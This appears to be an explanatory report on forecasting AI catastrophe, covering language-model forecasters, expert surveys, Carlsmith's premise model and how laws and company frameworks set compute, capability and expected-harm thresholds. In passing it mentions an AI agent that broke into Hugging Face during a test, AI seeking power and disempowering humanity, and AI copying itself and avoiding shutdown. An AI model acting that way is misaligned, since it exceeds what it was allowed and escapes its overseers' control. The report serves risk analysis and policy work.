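Another remedy is to add conditions to the forecast. In the invented example, asking separately about futures with and without an arms race would show that the pace of progress makes no difference. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that ten such yes-or-no factors would require forecasts for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to make but easy for language models. At least one company already tries something similar, though no studies show how well it works. The method can't adjust for a factor that nobody has thought to include.

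### Language models as risk forecasters

The Automated AI Risk Outlook, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026, uses language models to forecast harm. It takes four of the models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at most one per model family, and reports the median of their answers. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. They were forecasting a global catastrophe similar to the one in the panel's survey:

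| AI-caused catastrophe | Four language models | Panel's experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The condition in these forecasts is much milder than the panel's. Each model first predicts the highest score on the index six months ahead; the median prediction was 176 in March 2027. It then forecasts the risk again, assuming the score is at the 75th percentile of its own prediction. This assumption raised the probability of catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42.

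The language models' factor of 1.42 and the panel's twelvefold ratio measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that capability affects the models' forecasts less than the experts'. The factor compares a moderately surprising score with no condition at all, whereas the ratio compares two extremes. The panel's rapid scenario is only about 3.3 times as risky by 2030 as its unconditional forecast (1 / 0.3), and it assumes a far larger advance than six months of faster-than-expected progress on an index. Each language model also assumes a different score, its own 75th percentile, so the factor can't be used to work out how much risk a given number of index points adds.

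The evidence for trusting these forecasts comes from questions that resolve quickly. In July 2026 a language model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench. But in an earlier test by the institute, the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers told Astral Codex Ten that they thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Both people and models are also weak at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but it did solve one. If forecasters expect a condition to come true later than it does, they may also misjudge what the world will be like when it does.

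Taking the median of four models' forecasts corrects few of these errors if the models share them. The four disagreed about the probability of catastrophe by 2050, with estimates ranging from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that, across a much larger group of language models, estimates of existential risk varied only a fifth as much as those of AI researchers. Models trained on similar text could easily agree on a wrong answer. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw promise in simulated experts, but the report lists checking them against real outcomes as an unsolved problem and adds that human experts disagree too much to provide a firm standard.

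The Outlook includes some forecasts that can be tested against outcomes. It covers harm at several levels of severity, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, thinks the smaller, observable losses might provide some evidence about the larger risks. A good record of forecasting billion-pound losses would be useful, but a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity may have different causes.

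The institute is testing language models' conditional and causal forecasts on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, where it can observe the answers. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it many times, which gives them both the true effect of that change and the ordinary conditional probability. A model that can't distinguish the two in a game is unlikely to do so for AI policy, though one that can might still fail in the real world.

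## Single-number probabilities of catastrophe

Public debate about AI catastrophe mostly relies on single, unconditional probabilities, which people in the field call "p(doom)". They range from well under 1% to the 99.99% given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. To compare two figures, a reader needs to know what event each one describes, by what date, and how it was estimated.

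### Surveys of experts

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who underestimated AI's progress on tests, also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, point out that estimates varied widely within each group. The middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range, while the two groups' medians differed about eightfold. Three quarters of the superforecasters answered 1% or less.

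The wording of a question can also change the answer by several orders of magnitude. The tournament's organisers separately asked members of the public about the risk of extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median answer was 5% when they asked for a percentage, but less than one in 10 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. The experts were probably less suggestible, because most had already thought about the subject, but the organisers did not run the same test on them.

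Much higher figures come from a Delphi study at MIT. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. For each risk, experts in that field divided their probability among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on a civilisational scale, like the collapse of democracy worldwide. Assuming no new safeguards, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by 21% for the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective safeguards, both fell to about 12%, and no risk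 fell below 5%.

These figures alone do not give an overall probability of catastrophe, which depends on how the risks are related. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the same few scenarios caused all the catastrophes in the survey, the overall probability could be as low as the highest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one. Their categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both of the top two.

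MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents as its main result that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The paper itself more cautiously describes the figures as averages of what experts believe, and notes that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across the 10% threshold.

### Personal estimates

In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he was answering a question about p(doom), a term he said he hated. He gave no end date and did not define "badly", so no future event could show the estimate to be right or wrong.

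Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with a public warning about AI that a colleague, Jacob Coxon, had made when resigning. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also called the risk from existing models low, according to MyJoyOnline, so the estimate is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the period as "within the next decade", but the summary above the article says "this decade". That shortens the period from ten years to about four, which more than doubles the risk per year if the total stays at 10%.

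Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, gave a conditional forecast without a number. Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and wrote that "most people could die" in that case (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) has the full statement). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) also quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", but one reader might take "meaningful" to mean 2% and another 40%.

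Such statements are hard to correct for bias. Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing. Coxon had claimed the opposite bias, that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Axios adds that a 10% figure inside a laboratory can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology.

### Multiplied premises and reference classes

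Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI shows its working. Carlsmith split the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held. The first four were that building advanced AI that plans and acts strategically becomes feasible (65%), that people have strong incentives to deploy it (80%), that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do (40%), and that some deployed systems do seek power with very damaging results (65%). Together these come to

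0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 13.5%

The last two premises, that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity and that this is a catastrophe, lower the overall probability to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised it to about 10%, apparently without publishing which estimates had changed. A reader who doubts the 40% can replace it and recalculate, which nobody can do with Amodei's 25%, but the individual numbers are still guesses.

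Reference classes start from history instead. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected frequencies from events that superhuman AI might resemble. Different ways of combining them put the chance that it causes human extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Among these classes are:

| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
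| Arrival of a more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

No invention has caused human extinction, so the second row depends on an assumption about what to believe before seeing any evidence. Freitas-Groff uses a common statistical starting point, a beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.5. After n inventions without an extinction, it gives the next one a probability of

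0.5 / (n + 1)

This formula gives 0.6% for 81 inventions and 6.3% for seven, which are roughly the ends of the published range. An analyst can therefore change the answer tenfold by counting individual inventions instead of broad categories. The record is also biased, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it.

Freitas-Groff concludes that concern about AI does not rest on speculation alone, and that most of the reference classes do not support a probability of extinction above one half. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such classes provide no evidence about whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. The exercise is most useful for showing which comparison a forecaster must accept to reach a high or low number. A forecaster who relies mainly on what humans did to large mammals will give a much higher probability than one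 who relies on asteroid impacts.

### How far definitions explain the gaps

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI experts (2022) | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Tournament, superforecasters (2022) | Same | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| MIT panel (2025) | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar, from dangerous capabilities | By late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
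| Amodei (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Hubinger (2026) | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Christiano (2026) | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | "Meaningful" |
| Carlsmith (2021) | AI permanently disempowers humanity | By 2070 | 5%, later 10% |
| Freitas-Groff | Superhuman AI causes human extinction | By 2070 | 0.01–17% |

Probabilities vary greatly with the severity of the event being forecast. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, which is 5.6 times their figure for extinction. Loss of control is a still broader category, and Freitas-Groff's average estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control are 16% to 26%, compared with 0.03% to 4% for extinction. A newspaper that describes a forecast of lost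 control as a forecast of extinction could therefore exaggerate the risk many times over.

Different definitions of catastrophe could explain most of the gap between MIT's study and the forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament estimates of catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%, so their own highest estimate is about 60 to 2,000 times as high. But the tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths, while MIT set it at 1 million. If disasters 800 times as deadly are 800 times as rare, as a power law with an exponent of 1 implies, the two sets of forecasters may hardly disagree. Nobody knows the right exponent, though, and an event can also meet MIT's definition without killing anyone.

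The financial threshold is especially easy to reach if losses are added up over the whole period. Cybercrime is estimated to cost the world roughly $500 billion a year, or $2.5 trillion over five years, so AI would need to raise that total by only 4% to cause $100 billion in extra losses. The experts may instead have imagined a single event. It is also unclear where a loss of $50 billion belongs on the scale, since the level below "catastrophic" covers losses only up to $10 billion.

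Even so, differing definitions do not explain every disagreement between surveys. The 2026 expert panel's answers imply about a 16% chance by 2031 of an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The panel's threshold for deaths is far lower than MIT's, yet MIT's experts gave a higher probability to a single category of risk. They may have been thinking of harm to democracy, which the panel's question left out. They were also rating risks they had chosen to specialise in, and people tend to specialise in risks that worry them.

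Other gaps remain even when the definitions match. The tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their answers still differed eightfold. Hubinger's disagreement with the tournament's experts looks larger when the periods match. Hubinger's figure is above 10% within ten years, so it must also be above 10% by 2100, more than three times the experts' median. Four years of rapid progress may explain some of this, but the median expert on the 2026 panel still gave only 5% by 2100 for the less extreme event of AI killing a tenth of humanity.

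### Means and medians

The tournament reported medians and MIT reported means. For forecasts of rare disasters, the two can differ by a factor of ten or more. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay that builds on Carlsmith's model, Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six premises, assuming that somebody invents artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers gives

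0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 ≈ 18.7%

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one took the answer to every premise from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplied the six answers. About 51% of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. A single low answer is enough to make the product small, and the other answers can't raise it because none can exceed 100%.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that each of six premises is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. Each premise averages 50%, so the mean of the product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The median is 0.9³ × 0.1³, or 0.07%, which is more than 20 times lower. Over half of the mean comes from the one combination in 64 where all six premises are at 90%.

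Bates gives 1.6% as the best estimate of the risk. Its match with the invented example is a coincidence. The figure is the geometric mean of the simulations, which is lower than both their median and their ordinary mean. Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from switching to a different kind of average, although the essay presents it as the correction of an error in intuition. When the premises are drawn independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so the simulations still average about 18.7%. If people who give a low answer to one premise tend to give low answers to the others, the true mean is higher. Survey respondents who estimated the total directly gave 23.2% on average, which is some evidence of this.

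A decision about safeguards needs the mean estimate of risk if losses are weighed by their probability. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 46%, which gives a median of 1% and a mean of 19%. A safeguard would halve the risk and cost 5% of the value the catastrophe would destroy. If the median is used, the safeguard saves only 0.5% of that value and looks like a waste of money. The mean gives a saving of 9.5%, for a net gain of 4.5%. The mean is the right measure here because it counts the high-risk case, which accounts for most of the expected loss.

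Bates's distribution is still useful because it shows the value of further research. In the same example, someone who first learned which case was true would adopt the safeguard only in the high-risk one. The expected gain would then be 0.4 × (23% − 5%) = 7.2%, so the knowledge is worth up to 2.7% of everything at stake. Bates's recommendation to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low is better supported than the 1.6% figure.

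Narayanan and Kapoor worry that scoring rules encourage forecasters who are unsure of a risk to report the mean of their range, when the median may be closer to what they believe. But reporting that mean is not a bias, because it is the probability at which a bet on the catastrophe would be fair. In the example above, that probability is 19%, even though the risk is more likely to be 1%.

Averaging across people is harder to justify. If nine experts answer 1% and a tenth answers 90%, the mean is 9.9% and the median is 1%. Using the mean assumes the tenth expert has a one-in-ten chance of being right, which may be too high or too low. Bates's simulations and MIT's averages both treat disagreement between people as if it were one person's uncertainty. Using the median keeps one extreme answer from dominating, but it would ignore the tenth expert even if only that expert understood the problem.

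### Why debate did not close the gap

The tournament's organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would persuade each other. Participants had four months and could win prizes for good arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between long-run and short-run forecasts may not reflect bias, however, since anyone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away should forecast much more risk in the long run.

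Who took part probably mattered too. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which fear of AI catastrophe is common. About half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed had to spread their arguments over dozens of questions.

A follow-up in April and May 2023 removed some of these obstacles. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, wrote and held video calls only about AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction,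 or a collapse lasting at least a million years) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of this gap is weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, because the odds would have to rise from about 1:832 to 1:4. Three independent discoveries would be enough if each were about six times as likely in the dangerous world. Few arguments that people had already heard in 2023 could have that effect.

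The two groups made similar forecasts of AI's capabilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would happen next and how quickly. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about timing, and using 2100 as the end date magnifies it.

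The two groups' dates reflect different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the many species that died out when a more intelligent one arrived. New evidence within a few years is unlikely to settle which starting point is better. The best question the participants found was whether an evaluator such as METR would show by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

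A consistent forecaster's current estimate already averages over the possible answers to a question, so the two sides cannot both consistently expect the answer to bring them much closer. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried participant who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% would lower it to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance occurred and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. The average, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, is still 25%. The answer could bring the two sides together, but only if it surprised one of them.

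### Whether track records can settle it

Past accuracy doesn't settle the disagreement between the two groups. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of long-run risks. A few dozen questions measure skill imprecisely, which could hide a moderate correlation, but the result doesn't support claims that better forecasters are either more or less worried.

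Among both experts and superforecasters, those who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This is weak evidence about the risk itself. The superforecasters did better on this measure only because they were better at predicting one another, and many had worked together before. Narayanan and Kapoor add that participants in any repeat of the tournament might anchor on its published medians and converge without having learned anything.

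Some of the questions that resolve in 2030 should provide more evidence. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups expected a no.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records could not, even in principle, show that a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They estimate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of 100 million forecasts for the first to have a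 95% chance of doing better on the logarithmic score, and a trillion on the Brier score.

Most of that difficulty comes from giving the forecasters different questions, because one of them may simply get easier ones. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is 1% or more, and that luck cancels out. Write ε for the 1% floor and p for the true probability. The first forecaster's average advantage per question on the logarithmic score is

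∫₀^ε [p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))] dp ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025

The variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance of the right ranking is then

n ≈ 1.645² × variance / advantage² = 2.7 × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000

On the Brier score, the advantage is ε³/3 and the variance about ε⁴/3, which gives about 81,000. The middle column below repeats the calculation for different questions without the rounding in Narayanan and Kapoor's version:

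| Scoring rule | Different questions, their estimate | Different questions, recalculated | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 2 billion | 108,000 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 81,000 |

Even 100,000 questions is far beyond any tournament, but 99% of them don't help tell the forecasters apart, since the two differ only on questions with a true probability below 1%. A tournament made up entirely of such questions would need about 1,000. The cautious forecaster would answer 1% to all of them and so predict about ten events, but only about five would happen.

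Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who puts extinction at 1% with one who puts it at one in a million. If the first habitually answers 1% about events that almost never happen, then by the 3/n rule, 300 independent questions without an event would be strong evidence against these forecasts. It would take three million questions without an event to show that the true rate was no higher than the second forecaster's one in a million.

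Sample size is therefore a smaller obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, at least for exposing people who exaggerate rare risks in general. Their other objection, that skill may not carry over from one subject to another, is much harder to answer. A forecaster could pass a test of 1,000 rare events, such as dam failures and the sudden deaths of heads of state, and still be wrong about AI by a factor of 100. The test would show that events the forecaster gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, but none of the questions would concern the arrival of something more intelligent than people.

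## How laws and company frameworks use these forecasts

Most laws and company policies on AI risk apply once something easier to measure than the probability of catastrophe crosses a threshold, and few require anyone to state that probability. A compute threshold depends on the computation used to train a model, and assumes that more computation means more danger. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, and assumes that tests reveal this and that someone knows which abilities are dangerous. An expected-harm threshold depends on the damage a risk model predicts, and assumes that the prediction is accurate enough to compare with a limit.

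### Compute thresholds

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and places most duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is fifty times the European threshold and five times the Californian one.

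Developers know roughly how much compute a model will need before they train it, so a law based on compute can apply before anyone has tested the model. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Anthropic's safety policy, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, gives an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model two years later with a ninth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law would not cover the new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software built around a model and the computing power used to run it, and training compute measures neither.

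Lowering the threshold over time would cover more models, but also more harmless work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with that needed for common business and academic uses of AI. Every legitimate use needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. This is a strong argument against restricting compute to stop small-scale misuse, but it matters less for a law that uses compute only to decide whose models need safety tests.

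The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP. An official could raise that figure but not lower it, despite having to take account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as companies, whatever models they build. The bills in Congress partly do this. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a safety framework if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. As chips improve, a threshold set in dollars corresponds to more compute. If cloud prices keep pace with the recent 49% yearly gain in compute per dollar,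 $100 million will buy 2.2 times as much compute in two years.

The Kill Switch Act covers only systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured tests. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not have applied to that breach, because the agent used an unreleased model and the breach began in a test.

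### Capability thresholds

The leading developers set their own capability thresholds, which oblige them to add safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compared the versions available in July 2026:

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No threshold |
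| Biological weapons (lower threshold) | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons and use them |
| AI research | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress substantially faster than in the past | Twice the progress expected without AI's help, plausibly because of automation |

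Google DeepMind refers to expected harm but gives no figure for it. The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so the release of other chatbots since then does not raise the baseline. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares the harm with what would occur in a world without generative AI.

For biological risks, companies have applied safeguards without waiting for proof that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic took the precaution of treating Claude Opus 4 as over its lower threshold. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, although it said it had no "definitive evidence".

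Anthropic has had more difficulty with its upper threshold, which concerns help in making weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged that a literal reading of the threshold would already cover many models. Anthropic nevertheless judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed it, because the literal reading did not match the risk the company had in mind. It said it would probably revise the wording. Outsiders can hardly check whether a model has crossed the threshold if Anthropic does not apply the wording literally.

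Numerical thresholds are easier to check, but small tests can make them arbitrary. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Opus 4 improved scores on written laboratory protocols 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold, just under the 2-fold threshold Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials had few participants and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so 1.97 may be indistinguishable from 2 or from 1.82.

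### From accident rates to a limit

Aviation shows how regulators can derive a limit from an acceptable level of risk. The rule that a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours started from a record of about one serious accident per million hours. Regulators attributed a tenth of these to faults in aircraft systems, then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically:

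10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The 100 was arbitrary, but the accident rate came from data. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes to start from.

Lawmakers have so far set a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act uses similar figures. SB 53's definition does not specify how likely the harm must be for the risk to be "material". A $1 billion loss has an expected harm of $100 million a year if its yearly probability is one in ten, but $100,000 a year if it is one in 10,000.

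In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that companies estimate expected harm when setting capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola and colleagues, tries to set thresholds this way for the whole industry, so that outsiders can hold every company to the same minimum.

### The cyber calculation

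The calculation starts from the estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues divide that sum among ten kinds of attack, then estimate what a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add if anyone could pay to use it:

additional harm = extra attempts × their success rate × damage per success

| Attack | Baseline harm | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Additional harm |
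|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.3 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | $50 billion | 10% | 60% | $6 billion |
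| Four more advanced kinds | $90 billion | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $0.2 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

For ransomware against large firms, for example, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year. AI adds 5,000 attempts, of which 3,000 succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $12 billion. The 60% success rate comes from a test on a simulated company network. The researchers assumed the other inputs in the table.

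The estimated harm of $67.9 billion a year is 68 times the paper's reference point of $1 billion. However, SB 53 applies the $1 billion figure to a single incident, and the paper acknowledges that its total is mostly the sum of many small losses. In its model, only the two most damaging kinds of attack cost over $1 billion per success, and AI adds about 0.0026 such successes a year, or one every 380 years. The same inputs therefore suggest a very large yearly harm but almost no change in the risk that SB 53 describes.

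The baseline for those two kinds of attack also looks wrong. It implies about seven successful attacks a year costing at least $3 billion each, far more than appear in the public record. The researchers chose the inputs to make the ten rows add up to $500 billion, and none of the rows has independent support.

A $1 billion limit would also fail to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. The calculated harm from an older model that never completes the simulated attack is still $49.9 billion, because most of it comes from simple crimes. By this calculation, almost any capable, publicly sold model would be far over the limit.

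The estimate could be much too low because it counts only extra attempts. If AI also raised existing attackers' success rates for the first six kinds of attack to those in the table, the total would rise by $96.5 billion to about $164 billion. The paper's general formula includes this effect, but its calculation leaves it out.

The estimate could also be too high. It assumes that AI gives defenders no help. If defensive AI cancelled all the extra harm in the first four rows, about $18 billion would remain. The researchers take this as evidence that the harm from public access would exceed $1 billion under any reasonable assumptions. But most of that $18 billion depends on the 60% success rate. Multiplying SaferAI's estimates for the stages of a ransomware attack gives a rate of 8.4%, which would leave about $2.8 billion. If world cybercrime also costs only $100 billion, the low end of its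 range, the total falls to about $0.6 billion. Each of these assumptions is plausible, and together they put the harm below $1 billion.

How a company releases the model makes an even larger difference. The researchers assume that publishing the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would double the harm to $136 billion. Safety filters would reduce it to $39 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers would reduce it to $0.32 billion. To keep the harm under $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to 1.5% of what a public release allows. The figure for vetted customers implies a cut to about 0.5%, but nobody has measured whether vetting works that well, and at 2% the harm would be $1.4 billion. The calculation is most useful for deciding what an auditor should check, such as how often the vetting accepts a false identity.

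The proposed trigger applies once a model can complete all 32 steps of the attack on the simulated network within a fixed computing budget. It does not use the dollar figures. In ten attempts each, Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Mythos Preview six times. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule, but with the chosen type of interval, a single success is enough. Requiring a lower end above 5% would take three successes in ten. Ten failures would not prove a model safe either, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

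### Biological weapons and the pace of progress

Anterola and colleagues could not derive a number for biological weapons because there are no attack statistics to check it against. They also found no test that covers every step from planning to release, that several organisations have validated, and that models have not yet mastered.

They describe the evidence that would justify a trigger. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack, and a simulation would have to show a large enough increase in the chance of success, perhaps a doubling. The increase would have to come from obtaining materials, preparing the agent or delivering it, because models already do very well on planning tests. Nobody has published such estimates. The companies' lower thresholds already use similar wording, so the lack of data is the main obstacle to a common standard.

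For AI that speeds up AI research, the paper proposes a trigger that doesn't require an estimate of harm. It would apply when a company's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise at least five times as fast as their past trend for at least three months. OpenAI's threshold already refers to a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's to a twofold one. The researchers treat the two thresholds as equivalent because three months at five times the normal pace and a year at twice the normal pace both put a company one year ahead of the trend.

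They tested the rule on Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about four and a half months earlier, so the pace was

(161 − 145) × 365 / 134 ≈ 43.6 points a year

The company's earlier pace, measured between two models from 2024 and early 2025, was 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.7, well below five.

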